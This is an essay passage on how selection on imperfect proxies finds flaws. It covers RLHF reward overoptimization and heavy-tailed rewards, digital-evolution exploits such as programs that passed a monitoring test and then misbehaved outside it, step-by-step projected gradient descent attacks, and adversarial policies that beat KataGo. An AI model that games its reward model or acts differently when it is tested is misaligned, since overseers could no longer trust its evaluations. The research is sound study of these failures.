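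Selection on a proxy and sabotage lead to the same states when the states that score highest on the proxy are also worth the least. If the feed's designers cared only about diversity and well-being but still rewarded revenue and engagement, selection would reduce both diversity and well-being to 0, just as a saboteur would. This happens when the proxy and the true value compete for one fixed resource and the proxy contains nothing that the designers want for its own sake.

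### How far a model has moved

Engineers who train language models know their proxies are unreliable and try to limit the damage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. Engineers usually subtract a penalty from that reward if the language model moves too far from the original, hoping the reward model stays accurate near the kinds of answer it learned from.

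The penalty uses *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and an original Q, it is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two are the same and grows quickly as outcomes that were rare under Q become common under P. If a model originally gave a certain answer once in 1,000 times and now gives it half the time, with the other answers in their old proportions, the divergence is 0.5 ln(500) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.999), or about 2.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Keeping the best of n answers gives a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

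Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely. If the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, then for any target reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some model reaches the target while staying within that divergence.

Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, so rewards above 1,000 come once in a billion answers. A new model that gives such answers once in 100 times raises the average reward by more than 10, while diverging from the original model by about 0.15 nats. More extreme rewards require even less divergence. Rewards above a million originally come once in 10¹⁸ answers, and giving them once in 100,000 times brings the same gain for about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of e⁻ᵗ, each of these changes would require about 10 nats. With the heavier 1/t³ tail, the new model acts almost exactly like the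 original, except for rare answers with extremely high rewards. If those rewards come from errors in the reward model, the new model's answers are on average no more useful than before.

With light tails, the result reverses. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

The negative theorem proves only that such a model exists, and training might never find it. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together as the penalty weakens. They also note that capping the reward rules out extreme values. However, capping can introduce other errors. For example, capped rewards give a trading program no incentive to avoid very large losses. The search method also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad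 class of heavy tails, keeping the best of n answers can raise the reward no faster than a power of log n. This method therefore can't collect a huge reward at almost no divergence, though it can still select errors.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments) and also gave Starling 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly bell-shaped in most tests. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores for the chat model's texts, which are closer to real use, looked light-tailed.

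Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also ran an optimizer that searched for high-scoring sequences. The best one it found was of little use as an exploit. The chat model was so unlikely to write it that a model producing it 1 per cent of the time would incur a penalty of more than 13 nats, which would far outweigh the gain of about 0.02 in average reward. More than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences are possible, so a better one may exist, but they found no sign in these reward models of the very high rewards for a small penalty that the theorem describes.

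### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues had already measured what happens when answers are heavily optimized against a reward model. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score and scored the results with the gold model. As optimization increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

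They found simple formulas for the curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows d(α − βd) after picking the best of n answers and d(α − β log d) after reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the proxy. They fitted the first formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times. If the formulas hold that far, optimizing beyond those points makes the answers worse than they were before any optimization.

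Gao and colleagues attributed the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart. They expected no adversarial effects because the models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". Larger proxies and more data reduced the decline, but the size of the language model being optimized made hardly any difference. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. A cleverer attacker normally finds more flaws, so this is some evidence that the flaws came from the proxy and the amount of selection, although they tested only two sizes.

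*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar curve in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement learning formula to it. But the downturn isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selecting on a proxy does no harm if the proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, because it still ranks the answers perfectly.

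*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The training data ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and selection picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. More data made a proxy harder to exploit, but slowly. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and a 500-fold increase in comparisons raises that square root by only 40 per cent. The paper's theory also implies that the safe amount of KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so engineers must roughly square that number to double the safe amount.

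*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in a newer kind of training, where a language model judges each answer against a list of criteria. A weaker judge supplied the reward, and a stronger one from another company graded the model every 20 steps on questions from a different test. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46 per cent by step 600. The model had drifted into templated answers that satisfied general criteria such as being well organized. Dropping a random part of the criteria at each step reduced the decline on science questions from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18.

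An attacker in control of the same model could have brought the stronger judge's score close to zero by writing nonsense. Selection didn't, because nonsense would have failed with the weaker judge too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern more widely, with models that seldom fail at the task altogether but learn to look good under evaluation.

### Whether selection ends where an attacker would

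Light-tailed, independent errors can't produce these downturns. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in Gao's experiment depended on the quality of the answers, but they also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Dependence matters more for the comparison with an attacker, because only dependent errors can take V below average.

Not every kind of dependence does this. If V and X together follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the average V changes in a straight line with the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the slope as (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of V, b is the variance of X and c is their covariance. The slope is negative only if c is below −a. Higher scores then go with lower average V among ordinary items as well as extreme ones, and anyone who checked a modest sample would notice.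 A proxy can look good in ordinary use and do harm at the extreme only if its errors behave differently for different kinds of item.

A small change to one of Kwa and colleagues' examples shows how selection on a proxy can favour its errors. Suppose V follows the standard bell curve and the proxy is exactly right except for items with V between −3 and −2, which get a bell-shaped error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The errors have light tails, average zero at every level of V, and affect only about 2 per cent of items. V averages 2.9 among items that score at least 3, 1.9 among those that score at least 4, and −1.6 among those that score at least 5. As the threshold rises further, almost every item that meets it has V between −3 and −2 and a large positive error, and the average V approaches −2.

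About one item in 700 scores at least 3, and about one in 300,000 scores at least 5. A search through 1,000 items will therefore usually find a very good one, but a search through a million will usually find a bad one. Testing the smaller search would not reveal the larger one's failure.

Selection among right and wrong answers can have the same result. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a reward model whose scores for right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. Right answers have the higher average, but wrong answers have the wider spread. Picking the best of N answers helps at first and eventually does harm, and the two effects balance at about N = exp(g²/2s²), where g is the gap between the averages and s is the difference between the standard deviations. If the gap is 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers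 and 1.5 for wrong ones, the balance comes at about 7 answers. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, it comes at about 3,000. If the gap is also 2, it comes at about 80 trillion, more than any real search would sample.

Judged only on correctness, selection in this case converges on an attacker's choice, because a wrong answer is already the worst result. In the example with the noisy band it doesn't, since selection settles near −2 and an attacker would look for something lower. The result depends on where the errors are widest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the tail of the error gets thicker as V gets worse, and V has no lower limit, then strong enough selection makes the average V fall without limit. This can happen even when the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of V. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a related example in which V can't go below 0 and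 large errors tend to go with small values of V. Selection then drives V down to 0, and does so faster when the errors have lighter tails, so light tails don't protect against this when errors and value are linked in this way.

An attacker can create such a link, whereas blind search can only find one already present in the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent who knows which proxy a regulator will use and arranges for his own goal to be met wherever the proxy's error is large. Suppose a buyer's quality test overrates glossy products. A supplier who knows this can use his cheapest material in the glossy products and sound material in the rest. Before he did so, gloss only added noise to the scores, and requiring a higher score would still have brought the buyer better goods on average. Afterwards, the higher the score the buyer requires, the more of the cheap material he buys.

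## What evolution and market selection exploit

People who breed living things also select on proxies, and a 1970s experiment with flour beetles produced a well-known surprise. In 1962, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards had proposed that animals limit their own numbers for the good of the group. Critics replied that restrained animals leave fewer offspring than their less restrained neighbours, so restraint should die out unless selection between groups is very strong. The biologist Michael Wade imposed strong selection between groups in the laboratory. He kept sets of small populations of the beetle *Tribolium castaneum* and counted the adults every 37 days. In one set, he founded the next round only from the populations with the fewest adults, and in another, only from those with the most. In a control set, he did not select between populations.

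After nine rounds of selection, flour beetle lines selected for small populations averaged 20 adults per population and those selected for large populations averaged 178, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Wade reported in 1976 that the control populations had also shrunk, from over 200 adults to about 50. Flour beetles eat the eggs and young of their own species. The eater gains a meal at its neighbours' expense, so selection among individuals can favour cannibalism even as the population shrinks. Selecting for small populations probably added to this pressure, while selecting for large ones worked against it.

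Wade tested the lines and attributed the differences between them in part to four traits: how many eggs the beetles laid, how fast the young developed, how much the beetles weighed and how often they ate one another. Popular retellings usually stop at the cannibalism, but laying fewer eggs looks much like the restraint Wynne-Edwards had in mind. Wade selected populations by counting adults, so any inherited change that lowered the count improved a population's chances of being selected, whether or not people expected that change.

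Selection can also act on something that no single organism has. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) describes experiments in which Goodnight kept two species of flour beetle together and selected whole communities for the numbers or emigration rate of one species. The communities responded to selection, but the differences between the selected lines disappeared when he separated the species. When he paired a selected strain with an unselected strain of the other species, the differences in emigration returned but the differences in numbers did not. The change in numbers therefore depended on the genes of both species, and examining either species alone would not have revealed it.

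### Three exploits in simulated evolution

In a simulation, researchers can often trace an exploit to its exact cause. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from people whose evolving programs surprised them. In one, Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the cable that stops a plane landing on an aircraft carrier. He wanted them to brake quickly without straining the plane or the pilot. He expected a long search, but near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. The simulator had limited space for each number, and a force too large for that space rolled over to zero. With 16 bits, for example, the largest whole number is 65,535, and 65,536 becomes 0. A controller that braked hard enough could therefore register zero force and receive a perfect score for a landing that would have wrecked the plane.

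Another case comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas, where students' programs competed at five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose move encoding let it choose extremely distant squares. Opening with such a move won many games, because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. A crash counted as a loss for the program that crashed, so selection favoured crashing opponents, as a saboteur would have, whereas AlphaEvolve could gain nothing by crashing its polygon checker.

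The case that looks most like deception comes from Charles Ofria, who was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly outside it.

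Ofria made the test inputs vary as they did in the normal environment. Programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performs such a task half the time has an even chance of passing the test, and those that pass can then copy faster outside it. Ofria finally stopped the rise in copying speed by tracking speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors. Nothing in the programs represented Ofria or his purpose. Each version of his test deleted the fast programs it detected and left the others, so it selected for fast programs that it could not reliably detect.

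### Survival without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that market selection lets economists explain how firms behave without assuming that their owners know how to maximize profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago, each on a road picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only cars still moving are on that road. An onlooker might credit their drivers with foresight, but they were just lucky. If the petrol stations were on another road, the cars still moving would be there instead, without any driver having changed course.

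Alchian wrote that "individual motivation and foresight, while sufficient, are not necessary", but he did not claim that business people act at random. Owners also learn by trial and error. By his standard, a firm needs only a positive profit to survive. That profit may be far below the highest possible, so a mediocre firm among worse ones can last for years.

The same argument covers practices that hurt customers. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that competition leads businesses to take every opportunity to profit from people's weaknesses as well as their needs. They compare this to a supermarket checkout, where shoppers join whichever queue looks shortest, so a newcomer rarely finds one much shorter than the rest. Likewise, if exploiting a weakness is unusually profitable, somebody will do it. One of their examples is Cinnabon, which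 sells large, sugary cinnamon rolls where passers-by can smell them. They argue that somebody else would have thought of this if its founders had not.

Gyms are another example. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied three American health clubs and found that members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month came 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit.

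Firms do plan, and a gym owner may well have noticed that people overestimate how often they will exercise. But an owner who sincerely believes that a flat fee encourages exercise earns the same extra money. A rival who charges the same customer $10 a visit takes in $43 a month instead of $70, and has less to spend on rent, equipment and advertising. Selection therefore puts owners who understand the practice but refuse to use it at a disadvantage, and if one owner refuses, another may still exploit the weakness.

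Competition can fail to cure the problem, even though a rival could expose the trick to try to win customers. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, also economists, showed why in 2006. Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide, and a hotel sells it for $80 and makes the other $20 on overpriced extras. A rival that charges $100 and prices its extras fairly could warn the public. But a guest who hears the warning does best to book the $80 room and skip the extras, so the rival pays for the advertising and gains no customers.

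Markets don't exploit every weakness, however. Someone first has to discover a practice that exploits the weakness, and the practice has to earn more than it costs in lawsuits and lost reputation. Akerlof and Shiller devote a chapter to the people and agencies that resist such practices.

### Bad science without cheats

This kind of selection can also affect scientists, even though most of them want to find the truth. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models a community of 100 labs in which nobody cheats and nobody changes methods to get ahead. Labs that publish more pass their methods on to more new labs, just as successful professors place more of their students in academic jobs.

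Each lab has a level of effort e, from 1 to 100, and a power W, which is its chance of confirming a true hypothesis. In each time step, a lab starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, so more effort means fewer studies. One new hypothesis in ten is true. A lab confirms a false hypothesis with probability α = W/(1 + (1 − W)e). All labs start with e = 75 and W = 0.8, which gives α = 0.8/16 = 0.05. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

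After each step, the oldest of ten randomly drawn labs closes. The lab with the highest total payoff in another random ten then founds a new lab, which inherits its traits, though each evolving trait has a 1 per cent chance of changing slightly. Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of the model 50 times, for a million steps per run.

When only power could change, it rose until labs confirmed every hypothesis they tested, true or false. Nine in ten published findings were then false. When power stayed at 0.8 and effort could change, effort fell towards its minimum. The formulas explain why. For a lab that tests only new hypotheses at a power of 0.8, they give these expected numbers per 100 time steps:

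| Effort | Studies started | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The most careless lab publishes nearly nine times as many papers as the careful one. It also publishes more true findings, but readers would have to pick them out from 60 false ones. Selection for publications favours true and false findings alike, whereas a saboteur running the same lab would publish only false ones.

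Replication slows the decline in effort in the model but doesn't stop it, even under conditions that strongly favor replication. Journals publish every replication, at half the value of a new finding, and a lab whose finding fails to replicate loses 100 times what the finding earned. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort eventually fell to its minimum. In a simpler version without evolution, replication could make careful labs better off on average, but the highest scorers were still careless labs that had escaped detection. Since each new lab copies the best of a sample of ten, those few labs have far more influence than the average lab.

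Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the program from its written description and reproduced four of the five sets of results. The fifth, in which labs could evolve how often they replicated earlier work, was wrong because a coding error made the original program ignore the labs' replication rates. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) confirmed the error in a correction.

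In the repaired model, replication spreads until, after about 730,000 steps, it makes up nearly all research. A replication always earns half a point, while a careful lab's study of a new hypothesis has only a one-in-eight chance of earning a full point. But labs that replicate carelessly complete more studies, so effort falls. Eventually a careless study of a new hypothesis is more likely than not to come out positive, so new work again earns more on average than replication, and replication declines. The false positive rate climbs to 0.67, much as in the original model, so the main conclusion still holds.

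The evidence from real science is less clear than the model. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although a widely cited paper had called for higher statistical power in 1962. Selection against slow, careful methods would explain the lack of progress, but so would tight budgets or misunderstanding. The model also predicts that effort will decline, and the figures show no decline.

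The result depends heavily on what journals and employers reward. If negative results counted as much as positive ones, a lab's reward for new work would depend only on how many studies it started, and the careless lab's advantage would shrink from nearly ninefold to 1.6-fold. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, a 2019 follow-up by Smaldino and two colleagues, examines how common or prestigious negative results would have to be to slow the decline. In *The natural selection of good science* (2020), Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin let labs spend effort on theory to choose hypotheses more likely to be true, and found that this can keep research careful even without replication.

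### When selection counts as an agent

People telling these stories easily slip into saying that evolution cheats or that the market hunts for victims. The philosopher Samir Okasha examines such language in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). Biologists often treat an evolved organism as if it were an agent with a goal, such as leaving as many descendants as possible. Okasha accepts this if the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning its traits work together towards one overall goal. This condition fails when, for example, genes within one body compete to get into more than their share of the offspring. He is more doubtful about treating natural selection itself as an agent that picks the best variant, because that suggests selection reliably improves the population by some standard, which it often doesn't.

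By this test, Ofria's programs can fairly be said to have played dead, if this means only that their traits worked together to get them copied. But it is misleading to describe selection itself as if it had intentions. In Wade's control beetles, selection among individuals cut the populations by about three quarters, which didn't help the group or serve any plan to shrink it.

In an even clearer example from Lehman and colleagues, researchers let the mutation rate evolve in a population of programs, and it fell to zero. Most mutations do harm, so programs with fewer of them had better offspring in the short run, but the population lost its ability to adapt. An attacker would hardly stop looking for new attacks because most attempts fail. Saying that selection "looks for" flaws is harmless shorthand when exploiting a flaw brings an immediate advantage, but it misleads people if they conclude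 that selection will preserve the ability to find flaws later.

### The flaws that selection never found

These cases prove that blind search can find flaws that people missed, but they can't show how often it does. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody sends in a story about bugs that evolution failed to find, and usually nobody knows that those bugs exist. In the arcade game Q*bert, an evolutionary algorithm found a bug that raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million, and the game's original developers had not known about it after decades of play. This result doesn't show how many other bugs the algorithm missed.

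The bias also runs the other way, because many ordinary exploits go unreported. Researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish only the final, successful run. GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty programs, often works as intended, but in one trial it "repaired" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list. This passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. Measuring how often GenProg does this sort of thing would require knowing how many repairs it attempted.

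Evidence from outside computing has similar gaps. All twelve laboratory studies of group selection that Goodnight lists found a significant response. Group selection may be that reliable, but the journals in Smaldino and McElreath's model would also have produced a perfect record, because they never published failures to support a new hypothesis. Akerlof and Shiller collected weaknesses that companies exploit, so their collection can't include any that no company has discovered.

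A fair count would have to start from a list of flaws instead of a list of exploits. Researchers could plant 100 flaws in a simulator, only some of which raise the score, and make some much harder to reach than others. They would run evolution many times and record every run, including the uninteresting ones. They would also give the same number of tries to random sampling and to a skilled person told to break the simulator. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so repeating the test on old software whose bugs are now known would help.

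The Avida study of how complex features evolve comes closer to this standard than most of the anecdotes, because its experimenters named the feature in advance and reported that it appeared in only about half of the populations. To test markets in a similar way, an economist could, before looking at any products, list the biases that psychologists have found in laboratory experiments, and then check how many of them at least one firm makes money from.

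## Gradient descent as a method of attack

With image classifiers, unlike evolution or markets, researchers can fairly count how often the search fails. They can run the same search on every picture in a test set and report the share on which it finds no mistake. They look for *adversarial examples*, pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. In one well-known case, a network correctly labelled a photo of a tabby cat with 88 per cent confidence, then labelled it guacamole with 99 per cent confidence after a change too faint to see.

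Ordinary gradient descent produces adversarial images. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini says, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The attack keeps the parameters fixed, computes the slope of the same loss with respect to each pixel value, and changes the pixel values to raise the loss. This surprised Carlini, because nobody can run gradient descent on a compiled C++ program to find its bugs, so people have to find them one by one.

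### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The usual form of the attack is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train them to resist attack. It needs a correctly labelled picture and a limit on how far any pixel value may move, often 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The program then follows these steps:

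1. Change the picture at random, within the limit, to get a starting point.
2. Run the picture through the network and compute the slope of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Raise every value with a positive slope by 2, and lower every value with a negative slope by 2.
4. Move any value that has gone past the limit back to it. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 7 or 20 times.

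In symbols, the new x is Π(x + α sign(∇L(x))), where x is the picture, α is the step size, "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope, and Π is the projection. If a value was 100 in the original, starts at 103 and always has a positive slope, it moves to 105, then 107, then 108, because the projection reduces 109 to the limit.

Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A very simple classifier might put each value on a scale from 0 to 1, multiply it by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and add up the results. Moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that increases the total raises it by about 47. Moving every value up or down at random by the same amount typically changes the total by only about 0.12, because most of the changes cancel out.

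With a looser limit, Mądry and colleagues cut a handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy from 99.2 to 6.4 per cent using an attack that takes a single large step. They also tested whether PGD's success depends on where it starts by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses for each picture were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out rare, isolated points with a far higher loss.

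Nothing in this procedure represents a cat, a viewer or a defence. FAR AI makes the same point about AI systems that exploit one another, where the adversary may be just "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD", the standard form of gradient descent in training. Unlike evolution and market selection, PGD rewards failure itself, because a programmer has changed a minus sign to a plus to increase the classifier's error. The picture corresponds to the plan in Turner's objection, and the classifier to the grader.

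### What the gradient adds

We can calculate how much the gradient helps in a simple case. Suppose the classifier's answer changes at a flat boundary a distance r from the picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The gradient points straight at the boundary, so a step of length r reaches it. Random noise of length e is spread over all d directions, and its component towards the boundary follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation e/√d. The noise therefore crosses the boundary with probability about Φ(−r√d/e), where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z.

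For the 224 by 224 picture, √d is about 388, which gives these chances:

| Length of noise, as a multiple of the gradient step | Chance of crossing the boundary |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4 in 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 200 | 2.6% |
| 388 | 16% |

However long the noise, the chance never reaches 50 per cent, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary.

Real boundaries are often flat enough for the formula to work. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added random noise of length 31.4 to a photo, and the network mislabelled it "miniature poodle" once in every 1,000 tries. A flat boundary with that error rate would be 0.246 away, and PGD found the same error at 0.189. For a smaller picture, the formula predicted 0.081 and PGD found an error at 0.159. The predictions are off by up to a factor of two, which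 is small given that the noise added to the photo was 166 times as long as the change PGD needed. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples need no special explanation. If a classifier makes even a few mistakes in random noise, geometry implies that there are mistakes very close to the original picture.

An experiment with artificial data shows that random testing can miss such mistakes entirely. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a network that learned from a million examples to distinguish points on two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other. It made no errors on ten million random test points. But the learned boundary passed inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one along most of its axes, so the network misclassified some points on the spheres.

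A search that uses only the classifier's score has to estimate the gradient by trial. Changing one pixel value slightly gives an estimate of one slope, so estimating the whole gradient takes 150,529 runs of the classifier, one for each pixel value and one for the unaltered picture. Changing several values at once doesn't help much in general, because each run gives only one number and there are 150,528 unknown slopes. A program with access to the network's parameters can find all the slopes together with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

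A partial estimate takes fewer tries, but the resulting attack has to change the picture more. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if a search is confined to m random directions and the boundary is nearly flat, the shortest successful change it can find is about √(d/m) times as long as the best possible one. They tested this on two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and the average results were within 4 per cent of the prediction even when m was only a hundredth of d. For the 224 by 224 picture, the change is about 123 times as long as necessary with 10 directions, 10 times with 1,505, and twice with about 37,600. The number of tries needed for a given quality of attack therefore grows in proportion to d, unless the searcher knows enough about pictures to choose better directions.

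### Experts still aim the search

Researchers have often tested defences incorrectly, even though attacks this mechanical should make testing easy. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. In his talk, Carlini shows how one such defence, from a leading security conference, fails. The defended classifier correctly classified 92 per cent of ordinary pictures, and when he ran its designers' own attack on a sample, its accuracy rose to 100 per cent. Because following the gradient had improved accuracy, he reversed the direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

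PGD would have kept moving in the wrong direction indefinitely. A person had to notice that the attack was improving accuracy, which an attack should not do, and guess why. Carlini and colleagues measured how hard this kind of work is by giving it to AI agents. An agent built on a language model of the time broke 75 per cent of defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13 per cent of defences in researchers' own, messier code. Those models are long out of date, but the gap suggests that much of the difficulty was in understanding the code and setting up the attack.

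Attacks don't always require an expert. Carlini and colleagues note that searches that don't use gradients also break many defences, and misleading gradients can't misdirect them.

### Go programs that lose to bad players

FAR AI expected Go programs to be unusually difficult to exploit, because they are trained specifically to withstand an opponent and they look ahead before they move. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself and adjusting its network to favour moves that led to wins. This took more than 15,000 GPU days, where one GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day.

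In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program to beat it. The attacker's network started with random weights, learned only from its own moves, and faced successively stronger versions of KataGo. Gradient descent trained this network, but no gradients passed through KataGo's. The attacker could, however, run any position through KataGo's network, which let it predict KataGo's moves accurately when looking ahead.

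Training the first attacker took 20.4 GPU days, or 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. The attacker left a few stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early. It then passed too, ending the game. Under the rules KataGo was trained on, KataGo scored nothing for that territory because the attacker's stones were still there.

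The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games. They trained a second attacker against the patched program, which took 2,223 GPU days, about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. This attacker learned a different trick, luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

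This attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they had not simply become better at Go. Wang and colleagues also report that another group independently beat a replica of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo's is based on, in 65 per cent of games. The replica examined 800 positions per move.

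An idealized form of self-play ends, in theory, in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo met only opponents that played as it did. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this discourages exploration and leaves a program with a way of judging groups of stones that works in its usual games but fails on rings. An opponent that aims for a ring also has to play badly by ordinary standards, so early attempts would probably have lost, and self-play would have discarded them.

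Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun to start a small share of its self-play games from ring positions, after which it stopped losing to the original attacker. The second defence alternated between training a new attacker and retraining KataGo against it, for nine rounds. New attackers beat both:

| Victim | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the victim's |
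|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, first attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, second attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The attacker in the second row used a new trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones that it could not then win back because of a rule against repeating a position. The attackers in the other rows all captured rings of varying size and shape. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the older design. The new program lost 78 per cent of its games to an attacker that they had adapted to it, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.

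The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round KataGo when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096.

### A fixed target or a mind

These results support the idea that aiming a search at a fixed victim matters more than having a mind. KataGo's own training used the same kind of learning as the ring attacker and about seven times as much compute, but it was not aimed at KataGo's weaknesses and did not fix the one the ring attacker found. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either trick.

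However, this is not a fair test of a deliberate attacker, because those players wanted practice and analysis and were not trying to break the program. The search also had human help, since the researchers chose the victim, blocked the first trick and arranged the sequence of stronger opponents. A proper test would give the same frozen program to skilled players whose only task was to find a blunder, and count how many games they needed.

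It clearly matters that the victim is fixed. In most of the nine rounds, whichever side had trained last won most of the games. A retrained KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, then lost to the next one. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attacker took few resources, and they suggest defences that keep updating the program while an attacker is still learning.

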